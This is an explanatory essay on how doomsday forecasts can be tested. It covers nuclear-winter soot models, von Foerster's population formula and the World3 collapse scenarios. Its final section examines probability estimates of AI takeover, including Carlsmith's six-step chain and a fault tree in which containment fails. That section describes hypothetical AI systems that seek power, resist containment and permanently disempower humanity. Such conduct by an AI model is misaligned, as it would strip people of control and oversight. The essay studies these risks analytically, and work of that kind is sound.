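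The soot factor is just as uncertain. Toon and his colleagues used 20 grams of black carbon per kilogram of fuel in 2019. Measurements give about 7.7 grams for burning buildings and 0.5 for forests. A rough calculation for 100 Hiroshima-size fires, with all the fuel burning, shows how much these two inputs matter:

| Fuel per square metre | Soot per kilogram | Total soot |
|---|---|---|
| 210 kg | 20 g | 5.0 million tonnes |
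| 210 kg | 7.7 g | 1.9 million tonnes |
| 39 kg (Hiroshima) | 20 g | 0.9 million tonnes |
| 39 kg (Hiroshima) | 7.7 g | 0.4 million tonnes |

The lowest total may be too low. Most of the building data come from small experimental fires, and a fire several kilometres wide might run short of oxygen and produce more smoke. Cities also contain oil, and burning oil slicks from the Deepwater Horizon spill gave off 39 to 53 grams per kilogram. But 20 grams per kilogram is still an assumption. In *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) considered the smoke from a single large urban fire very uncertain, because they doubted estimates of how much fuel was present and how much of it would burn. Both numbers are still in doubt forty years later, although they can be measured without a war. Fuel surveys and large test burns would be link tests, though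 less conclusive than the uranium ones, because fires burn differently in different cities, such as Kanpur and Hamburg.

### The Los Alamos simulation

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from the same 100-bomb war instead of assuming them. They modelled the rising fireball, the spread of the fire and then the climate. They found small, brief temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter.

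Reisner's team got a soot total not very different from Robock's, but they deliberately exaggerated the soot factor. They assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which the National Academies treat as equivalent to 1,000 grams per kilogram. In the version with the fiercest fires, the 100 cities produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, so on that reckoning the fires consumed only about 3.7 million tonnes of fuel. The calculation with 210 kg per square metre burns 250 million tonnes, nearly 70 times as much. The committee adds that with a realistic soot factor, the climate effect in Reisner's simulation would have been too small to notice.

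The two sides disagree mainly about how much burns and how high the smoke goes. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison of the two groups, also traces the difference to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. In a published 2019 comment, Robock and Toon objected that Reisner's team had picked an area with too little fuel to support a firestorm and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. Both criticisms have some force. By a 1965 rule of thumb, a firestorm needs at least 39 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, a light wind and a burning area of more than 1.3 km². Hamburg's firestorm peaked two to three hours after the bombing.

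The Los Alamos side can answer that the other models don't simulate fires. Their users typically assume that every bomb starts a firestorm, and place the soot just below the stratosphere, where sunlight will lift it the rest of the way. This ignores collapsed concrete, which smothers the fuel, and wind, which mixes cool air into the smoke and keeps it lower. Moisture, by contrast, can raise the smoke by several kilometres, because water condensing in it releases heat. The firestorm assumption failed in one of the only two real cases. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn. The 2025 committee thought it unlikely that every explosion would start a mass fire.

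A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020), produced both results with one model. It simulated individual smoke plumes and put the resulting soot into a climate model. ZME Science reports that fires in dense urban areas cooled the simulated planet by 1 to 1.5 °C, while suburban fires had little or no effect. The dispute therefore seems to be less about how the atmosphere works than about what there is to burn in cities that might be attacked, and finding that out could settle much of it.

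### A forecast that failed in Kuwait

The nuclear-winter researchers made one public forecast that was later checked against real fires. In January 1991, as war with Iraq approached, Sagan and some of his colleagues warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt agriculture in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Gulf and cooled it by several degrees, but the effects stayed regional. Sagan later acknowledged in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

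Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke used aircraft to measure the smoke that spring. The wells were emitting about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, and in places the smoke absorbed three-quarters or more of the sunlight. But the particles were fewer and less black than forecasters had expected, and the smoke stayed low and didn't last long. Fresh soot repels water, but within a day or two it picks up a coating that lets cloud droplets form on it, so rain tends to remove smoke that rises slowly.

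This failure was embarrassing for people who were asking governments to trust their estimates of much larger fires, but it is weaker evidence against nuclear winter itself. Hundreds of burning wells scattered across a desert make hundreds of modest plumes, while a firestorm concentrates its heat in a single column. Someone who believed in nuclear winter could have used this difference to predict that the smoke over Kuwait would stay low. Sagan didn't, which supports the Los Alamos view that modellers should calculate the height of the smoke rather than assume it.

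### Smoke that lifts itself

Forest fires have since confirmed that sunlight can raise smoke through the stratosphere. In August 2017, thunderclouds created by wildfires in British Columbia carried smoke to an altitude of about 12 km. Over the next two months it rose to 23 km. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, reproduced the climb in a climate model in which 2% of the smoke was black carbon. Smoke from the bigger Australian fires of 2019 to 2020 climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020, and some reached 35 km. The model matched this observed rise with about 2.5% black carbon.

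The modellers calibrated the black-carbon share to fit the rise, so these matches are weaker evidence than they seem. Field measurements in temperate forests provide an independent check. They give roughly 0.55 grams of black carbon and 18.5 grams of fine particles for each kilogram burned, so black carbon makes up about 3% of the smoke. That is close to both fitted values, though the measurements vary a lot from fire to fire. If the match had required 30% black carbon, it would have counted against the model of self-lofting.

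The model did worse on a harder test, predicting how long the smoke would stay up. Yu and colleagues found that the 2017 smoke disappeared from the stratosphere about 40% faster than the standard model predicted. They attributed this to chemical reactions that destroy the organic part of the smoke, and adjusted the model to include them. Black carbon resists these reactions better, so the correction may matter less for a very sooty urban fire. Some nuclear-war simulations avoid the problem by assuming that the smoke is pure black carbon, but such smoke rises faster and higher, and stays up longer, than any yet observed. Volcanic particles have an e-folding time of about two years. At that rate, less than 1% would remain after a decade, compared with 32% at the 8.7 years that Mills and colleagues calculated.

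The Australian fires also allow an estimate of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee put the total smoke at 7.5 million tonnes, give or take 5 million. Three studies estimated the amount that reached the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 million tonnes. From these figures, the committee estimated that 28% of the smoke got there, plus or minus 27 percentage points. In the 1983 model, about 8% of the black carbon from burning cities reached the stratosphere, which is well within that range. In the later models, most of it does, which looks high. But many of the Australian fires never produced a thundercloud, and the share would probably be larger for the most intense week alone, so the Australian figure doesn't help much in choosing between the models.

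The fires also differ in scale. If 1.1 million tonnes of Australian smoke reached the stratosphere and 2.5% of it was black carbon, that is less than 30,000 tonnes of black carbon. The regional-war scenario has about 180 times as much. Reisner's team pointed out that the small climate effect in their model was consistent with the effects of large forest fires. But those effects are also consistent with the other models, since nobody expects 30,000 tonnes of soot to cause a nuclear winter. Similarly, the world's wildfires emit about two to four million tonnes of black carbon in a typical year without causing a nuclear winter, because most of it never reaches the stratosphere.

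The wildfires are therefore good evidence that smoke can lift itself, and fair evidence of how fast it rises. They are poor evidence of what a burning city would send up, because forests contain different fuel, burn differently and make less soot than cities do.

### From less sunlight to less food

Volcanic eruptions provide the best check on the cooling. They put sulphate particles into the stratosphere, and satellites and thermometers record how much sunlight the particles block and how far temperatures fall. The check is imperfect because sulphate mostly reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it, heating the stratosphere and damaging the ozone layer in a different way. Eruptions can still test whether a climate model responds correctly to a sudden drop in sunlight.

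The step from cold to hunger depends much more on assumptions. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used a climate model to study six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and put the resulting weather into models of crops and fisheries. Most of their scenarios were wars between India and Pakistan (Responsible Statecraft, 2022). With 5 million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. The larger wars between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

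These totals assume that countries stop trading food. That may be realistic after a nuclear war, but it is a guess about politics that no crop model can test. The effect on crops is uncertain too, because researchers have studied gradual warming far more than sudden cooling, and they can't simply reverse the warming results to predict the effects of cooling. The famine estimates also depend on the soot estimates, so the figure of 255 million would not apply if the regional war produced 0.4 million tonnes of soot instead of 5 million.

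The National Academies committee has proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one nuclear explosions, and wants research groups to run their models on the same inputs. Climate scientists have compared their models this way for decades. The comparison would show which disagreements come from the models and which from their inputs, though models that share a mistake could still agree. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that scientists remain divided after the committee's review.

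### How likely is the war?

All of these calculations assume that a war has already started, and soot measurements can't help estimate how likely that is. The 81 years since nuclear weapons were last used in war, in August 1945, favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by a likelihood ratio of only about 2, so most of any estimate has to come from judgement about near misses, leaders and alliances. In 2023 the National Academies reviewed the methods for analysing this risk and found, in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, "a need to improve the understanding of the physical effects of nuclear weapons", and of the psychological, social and political consequences. Multiplying a guessed probability of war by a disputed number of deaths therefore won't give a reliable expected death toll, but it can support some comparisons. A policy that halves the chance of war without changing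 how the war would be fought also halves the expected deaths, whether Robock or Reisner is right about the smoke.

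## Population doomsday and world collapse: models that agree until the turning point

Nuclear-winter models start with a war and don't predict when it will happen. Other modellers have predicted dates by extending long-running global trends to the point where they must break. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. By their formula, the world's population would become infinite around that day. In 1972 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a book of computer scenarios. In most of them, industry and population collapse before 2100. Von Foerster's date has now passed, and in the best-known MIT scenario industry starts to shrink in the present decade. Both models agreed fairly well with the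 data for about thirty years.

### Why the formula reaches infinity

A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals. It becomes enormous, but there is no date on which it becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his students thought that people could do better than this. They argued that humans communicate and form "coalitions" to solve their problems, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), so a bigger population might grow at a faster rate. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then

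dN/dt = N² / C

where C is a constant. The solution is

N = C / (T − t)

where t is the year and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. Suppose that T is 64 years away. The population doubles by the time 32 years remain, doubles again by the time 16 remain, and again at 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 64 years. A graph of 1/N makes the date easy to see, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out. The graph is a straight line sloping downwards, and the population becomes infinite where the line reaches zero.

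Von Foerster and his students fitted a slightly more general curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

An exponent this close to 1 means that the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the population. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so naming a particular Friday, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The conclusion was at least partly a joke too. *Time* magazine wrote soon afterwards that he didn't expect infinitely many people and wanted to dramatise the danger of rapid growth.

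The formula leaves out births, deaths, food and land, and assumes only that more people means faster growth. That idea has some merit. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that surplus output per person followed the same kind of accelerating curve until the early 1970s, as one would expect if larger populations invent more. But mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the article that presented the formula "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and its authors defended it vigorously.

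### A good fit during a slowdown

The table compares the formula with the UN's estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

Through the 1970s and 1980s the formula gave better projections than most demographers did, and textbooks cited it, usually at face value. The real population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still ahead in 1994. Population began to fall behind in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily, and the formula failed very quickly after that.

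The formula's figure for 1990 looks like its best result, but the real and predicted curves were about to cross. Between 1975 and 1990 the formula's population grows by about 2.3% a year, while the real one grew by less than 2%. The formula needs the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 5.9% in 2010. The real growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then declined. The acceleration had therefore ended some thirty years before the real population fell below the formula's. Population accumulates, so a change in its growth takes a long time to show up in the total, especially if the real total was ahead of the formula's to begin with. Testing the formula on growth rates would have given good reason to doubt it by the 1980s, when its population totals still looked excellent.

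Anyone could also have calculated in 1960 that the formula would have to fail. It requires growth of more than 14% a year by 2020. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so even if nobody ever died, each of them would need to have a baby about every 21 months. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev points out that human fertility has biological limits. He explains that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, particularly among children, and that this decline could not continue once few children were dying. Couples then began to want fewer children, and surveys almost everywhere now find that people want about two. Researchers can measure death rates, birth rates and desired family size separately, as link tests, without waiting for 2026.

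*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) adds a mathematical reason to distrust the curve near its end. It derives von Foerster's formula as an approximation to another growth equation. The approximation is good only while population size has little effect on the growth rate, but near the doomsday date that effect is enormous.

### Later dates for doomsday

The margin of 5.5 years covered uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not about the shape of the curve. Quite different dates fit the same history. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, gets a "reasonably nice fit" with doomsday in about 2100 and an exponent of 1.17.

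This makes it easy to rescue the formula by refitting it. *Hominid evolution* (2010) reported that no significant deviation from the formula was clearly observable yet, although the 1960 version was by then almost four billion people too high. The paper's refitted curve, which put doomsday in about 2040, agreed well with the data before 2000. But it gives 8 billion people for 2010, a billion too many, and 15 billion for 2024.

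When Yakovenko refits the curve to data from 1700 to 2000, the predicted doomsday moves only to 2030. But he finds that population before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. Von Foerster and his students had claimed that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. By Yakovenko's estimate, her demographers would have been wrong by about a thousand years, because they couldn't have known about the industrial revolution. He attributes the faster growth after 1700 to fossil fuels.

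Yakovenko proposes a replacement that will be much quicker to test. It has population peaking at about 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falling, whereas the UN expects growth to continue until the mid-2080s, to about 10.3 billion. Selecciones (2026) reports UN data that put the population at more than 8.3 billion in February 2026. That is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower.

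The day itself passed without incident. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) relays the assessment of the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who dates the peak in growth to the early 1960s and thinks the model matched reality only until the demographic picture changed. The economist Javier Birchenall, whose comments in *Science* Tiroler Tageszeitung reports, blames the habit of treating a temporary pattern as a timeless law, and he thinks forecasts of AI progress deserve the same caution. People who now fear depopulation can make the mistake in reverse. Birchenall illustrates this by applying Japan's current natural decline of 0.77% a year to the whole planet, which he has empty on 5 May 3108. (By my reader's pocket calculator, a steady 0.77% would still leave about two million people alive that day, but the point stands.)

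### What growth runs into

The MIT group tried to supply what von Foerster's formula lacked, an account of what would stop growth. They built on a simpler world model by Jay Forrester, the founder of a method called system dynamics, which *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes as the beginning of global modelling. Their own model, World3, has five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down:

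stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow

Births add to the population and deaths reduce it. Investment adds to industrial capital, and wear and tear reduces it. Non-renewable resources can only decrease. Two feedback loops drive growth in population and capital. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more capital produces more output, some of which people invest in more capital.

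Resource depletion can end this growth well before the resources run out. As the easily reached ores and fuels are used up, industry has to put more of its capital into extraction, which leaves less for farms, health services and new factories. Eventually investment is too low to replace worn-out machinery, food production falls, and deaths rise. Pollution can have a similar effect by damaging health and harvests. This damage is delayed, so pollution in the model can rise far past a safe level before anyone notices the harm.

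The researchers ran World3 from 1900 to 2100 under twelve sets of assumptions. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, concentrates on four:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | historical patterns continue | collapse as resources run down |
| Double resources | twice the original resources | collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | double resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | late decline, no collapse |
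| Stabilised world | the same technology, small families and a deliberate limit on industry | no decline |

In the standard run, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, as Resilience summarises it.

### Different futures with the same past

A toy calculation shows why decades of data cannot distinguish the standard run from the run with double resources. Suppose industry uses one unit of resources in 1900 and its use grows by 3% a year. An initial stock of 1,600 units runs out in about 2030. A stock of 3,200 lasts only about 23 years longer, because by then industry is consuming so much each year.

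In 1972 these two worlds have the same factories, population and yearly consumption. The world with fewer resources has used about 15% of them and the other about half that share, but nobody can calculate the share without knowing how much was in the ground in 1900. If extraction costs start to slow growth only when half the stock has gone, output is identical in both worlds until about 2008, so output figures up to then fit both worlds equally well, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

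Scenarios that differ in people's choices are no easier to tell apart. In the version of the stabilised world that Herrington used, the new policies begin in 2002, so earlier data cannot show whether the world is following them.

### Which scenario came closest?

Graham Turner made the first of these comparisons in 2008, using thirty years of data. Of the three scenarios he tested from the 1972 book, the standard run fitted best, and his updates in 2012 and 2014 reached the same conclusion. But he left out the run with double resources, so his result favoured the standard run over the technology and stabilised scenarios without testing whether a shortage of resources or pollution would cause the collapse.

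Herrington repeated the exercise with ten variables, including births, deaths, food, industrial output, pollution and human welfare, and added the missing scenario. She used a version of World3 that the modellers had recalibrated to data up to about 1990 and revised again in 2004. Her first measure combined the gap between the model and the real data at the latest date with the gap between their rates of change over the last five years. She calculated her second, the normalised root mean square difference, by squaring the gap at each date, averaging the squares, taking the square root and dividing by the average of the real data. A value of 0.1 means a typical miss of about 10%.

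She then counted how often each scenario fitted the data most closely, allowing ties. Comprehensive technology was closest 7 times, double resources 6, the standard run 4 and the stabilised world 3. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough. Of the two leading scenarios, double resources ends in collapse and comprehensive technology in a gentle decline.

The scenarios differed only slightly in accuracy. For population in 2020, double resources and comprehensive technology were both 5% too low, the standard run was 6% too low and the stabilised world was 11% too low. If a reasonable model typically misses by 10%, with errors that follow a bell curve, these figures favour the standard run over the stabilised world by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. The ratio between double resources and comprehensive technology is 1. The resource figures should have been the most useful, but every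 scenario was anywhere from 15% too low to about 15% too high, depending on the estimate of the original stock.

Herrington calls the overall agreement a testament to the original work. Some of it comes from her method, because where the units differed she scaled the data to match the model in 1990, and she scaled the welfare index to match it in 2000. The model's rates of change look much less accurate than its levels. In all four scenarios, food per person and the death rate were moving in the opposite direction from the real figures. Five-year changes are noisy, and Herrington warns that one more data point could alter her ranking. But the growth rate was the first sign that von Foerster's formula was failing, so I would not dismiss these mismatches as noise.

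The revisions to World3 also postponed the test. Herrington notes that the scenarios separate later in the newer version than in the 1972 one. Recalibrating a model is reasonable when better data arrive, but a modeller who does it every couple of decades may never reach the years when the scenarios disagree.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) went further and used a computer to search for better values of 35 parameters. They compared the model with eight data series over the last fifty years, or thirty for services, and gave the more reliable series more weight. The weighted error was 0.332 for the standard run and 0.347 for double resources, so the standard run fit very slightly better, the reverse of Herrington's order. The search reduced the weighted error to 0.272, although the error for human welfare doubled.

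Some of the improved values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%. This calibration, with 35 adjustable numbers, is the kind that Oreskes and colleagues distrusted.

The recalibrated model projects a collapse between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion, so it can be tested soon. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the model's industrial curve with vehicle production and does not find the marked slump projected by 2025. Vehicles are only one industry, though, and Nebel and colleagues had warned against relying on the exact timing. They also say that the model's equations hold only during growth, because people would reorganise their economies in a collapse. That is sensible, but it means that World3's users trust its famous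 downward curves less than the rest of the model.

### If the scenarios are not predictions

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticised system dynamics as "measurement without data". Other economists objected that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to find more, use less or switch to something else. Herrington replies that the technology scenario already includes very optimistic assumptions about innovation, and that prices don't reflect the full cost of depletion and pollution.

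Nordhaus's criticism about data still holds up. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) recalibrated World3 to the years 1995 to 2012 but declined to assess whether the world would overshoot its physical limits, because no accurate data on those limits existed. Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, has admitted that fossil fuels proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He now expects pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to end growth instead.

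The modellers usually say that their scenarios are not predictions. This is a fair answer to critics who wrongly claim that the book forecast the exhaustion of resources by 1990. Each scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions were true, and the modellers ran twelve to show how the system behaves. But if the world departs from one scenario, defenders of the model can say that that scenario's assumptions weren't met and turn to another. If no likely course of events would have counted against World3, a close fit with events is very weak evidence for it.

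The scenarios predict that growth in industrial output will end before 2100 unless people change how they live. Continued growth until then would refute this prediction, but that test would take until the end of the century. A prosperous 2035 would count against the standard run, but a defender could respond by doubling the model's assumed resources, which delays the downturn by 23 years in the toy calculation.

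A better test would examine the links that lead to collapse. In the standard run, the share of capital that goes into extracting resources has to rise before output falls, and statisticians can measure that share for mining and energy. Turner looked at a related quantity, the energy that oil producers get back for each unit they use, and found that it was declining. For the pollution scenario, the important links are how much a given amount of pollution damages harvests and how long that takes. Modellers could publish the values they expect for the next ten years and the results that would make them abandon a scenario. They would have to do this before the data came in, because a model whose resource estimate can be doubled afterwards will fit almost any decade of growth.

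## AI takeover: multiplying the probabilities of a scenario

World3's builders could at least compare their curves with decades of figures on population and industry. No such figures exist for AI systems taking power from people, so most estimates of this danger have been probability chains. The best known is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

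### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to work out what power over people would let them do. Such a system could have a reason to seek power even if nobody had given it that goal, because power helps with almost any goal. It could also resist people's efforts to contain it, unlike the radioactive contamination from a reactor accident.

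These are his six steps, with the running total after each.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
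| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six numbers are Carlsmith's own judgements. The 80% allows for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs will do most of the work, leaving little need for systems that plan. For the third step, he expected that giving a machine-learning system exactly the right goals would be very difficult. But he also expected tests to reveal many of the problems before release, and thought companies would have good reasons not to release a system that might act against them. The fourth step could fail because smaller incidents had already frightened people into acting. He gave the fifth step 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He admitted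 that he hadn't thought much about the last step.

### Moving two of the numbers

Two of the steps each have a probability of 40%: safe systems are much harder to build, and serious damage grows into a permanent loss of power. Changing these two probabilities and keeping the other four fixed gives the following totals.

| | Loss of power 10% | Loss of power 40% | Loss of power 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
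| **Safe systems much harder 10%** | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| **Safe systems much harder 40%** | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| **Safe systems much harder 80%** | 2.6% | 10% | 21% |

Two people who agree on four steps out of six can end up with total probabilities of one in 300 and one in five. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all the steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

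The later increase to more than 10% came without new values for the individual steps. Raising both of the 40% steps to 57% would produce it, but so would many other changes. No instrument exists to measure the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster will escalate into a takeover, whereas physicists in 1940 could use a cyclotron to narrow an equally wide range for the critical mass of uranium.

### A tree without numbers

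An earlier model avoided this problem by leaving the probabilities out. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree of the kind that reactor engineers use. Their scenario starts with a "seed AI" that improves its own software or hardware again and again until it is far more intelligent than people. Six conditions must then all hold for a catastrophe:

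- it is possible to reach superintelligence this way;
- somebody builds the seed AI;
- containment fails;
- the designers fail to give the system safe goals;
- the system doesn't develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Each condition is either true or false. Barrett and Baum thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Reactor engineers could count pump failures, but there are no records of how often people fail to contain a superintelligence.

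The tree is still useful for finding places to intervene and earlier events worth monitoring. A review board could stop a risky project, designers could keep a system disconnected from the outside world, and other AI systems might restrain one that misbehaved. But an analyst who assigned probabilities to the tree's branches would have to allow for common causes, as at the reactors, because a team that misunderstands its own system is likely to get both its goals and its containment wrong.

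Self-improvement matters much less to Carlsmith's scenario, so his chain and this tree cover overlapping but different routes to the same outcome. Unlike a single chain, a fault tree can combine several routes with an OR gate. If two independent routes each had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%.

### When more uncertainty looks like less risk

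In 2023 the MTAIR project, which Joe Brenton had suggested as an answer to Cowen, turned the six steps into an interactive model. Users move a slider for each step and see how the total changes. They can also substitute the answers of specialists who had reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, and give some weight to considerations outside the chain, such as the poor record of earlier predictions of doom. The specialists' answers vary enormously. The project's modellers say it is common for one expert on AI risk to give 15% and another 80% for the same step, a gap that would be very unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

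Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, had already tried to include this variation in the calculation. For his essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, he surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He asked them to assume that somebody invents human-level AI, and he added a step to exclude disasters that people cause on purpose. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. Bates then picked a random respondent's answer to each question, multiplied these answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%. His headline figure was their geometric mean, 1.6%.

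The method comes from an analysis of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when many estimates put the number of civilisations in the galaxy high. It works well for that problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the galaxy contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of an empty sky, so seeing one should not surprise us.

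Now suppose the coin decides whether AI is certain to destroy us or certain not to. Half of the possible worlds are safe, but we don't know which kind we live in, so the risk is 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. With more steps, the risk is still the average of the possible values. If each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with even odds and independently of the other, the product is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The geometric mean of these is 9%, but the probability of a catastrophe is their average, 25%.

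The MTAIR modellers found the same pattern in their own version. As they made the inputs more uncertain, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average hardly moved. A person deciding how much to spend on safety needs the average, so Bates's 1.6% is not a good replacement for 18.7%. He concedes that people could argue over whether his figure represents fair betting odds, and says he cares more about the spread than any single figure.

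He used the spread to find which answers best separated the simulated worlds with low risk from those with high risk. Apart from the question about deliberate misuse, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. Experts and other respondents mostly agreed about the rest of the chain, but on average the experts gave a 76% chance that such a system would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents.

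### Linked steps and missing routes

Many people who are more worried than Carlsmith object to multiplying a chain of probabilities. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but this is hard to do in one's head. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and each of four steps has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Someone who looks at the steps one at a time will give each of them 50%, and multiply to get 6%. The true answer is about 33%, because nearly all the catastrophes happen in the careless world. Someone who learns that the first three steps have happened should be almost sure that they are in the careless world, and should give the fourth step nearly 90%.

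There is some evidence of this effect, though not everywhere. The people in Bates's survey gave an average of 23.2% when he asked them for the total directly, not far above the 18.7% from multiplying. A panel of superforecasters gave 1% directly, five times what their separate answers imply. (Some of that gap may come from combining medians, because the forecaster in the middle on one question needn't be in the middle on the next.)

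Carlsmith acknowledges that the chain also leaves out some routes to takeover. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, or a system might seek power without having all three of his properties. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model raised the possibility of a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which might never cause a trillion dollars of damage along the way.

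*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the chain frames the question as how we might avoid a catastrophe, when it should be how we reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and a cautious forecaster gives each of them 80%, the risk is 26%. If survival instead requires six things to go right, and the forecaster again gives each of them 80%, the risk is 74%. Arithmetic can't settle which list is right, because that depends on whether disaster is what happens when nobody does anything special. Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about that question.

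Still, replacing the chain with a single guess doesn't remove the problem, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith tried three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six. He also had reasons to think his estimate might be too high. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who had come to the subject because they were worried.

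Another criticism is that nobody should use ordinary probabilities here at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, considers a six-sided die with a star on one side. Three other sides might also have stars, but you haven't seen them. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least one in six and at most four in six. CSET proposes reporting both numbers, which it calls belief and plausibility, because most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance rather than chance. Reporting both seems more honest than writing 5%. It would leave a government with a very wide range, but that width reflects how much is unknown.

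### Where the estimates part

The chain is useful for showing where people disagree. The forecasting organisation Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate a probability for each step, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | 2021 report | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to build by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
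| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

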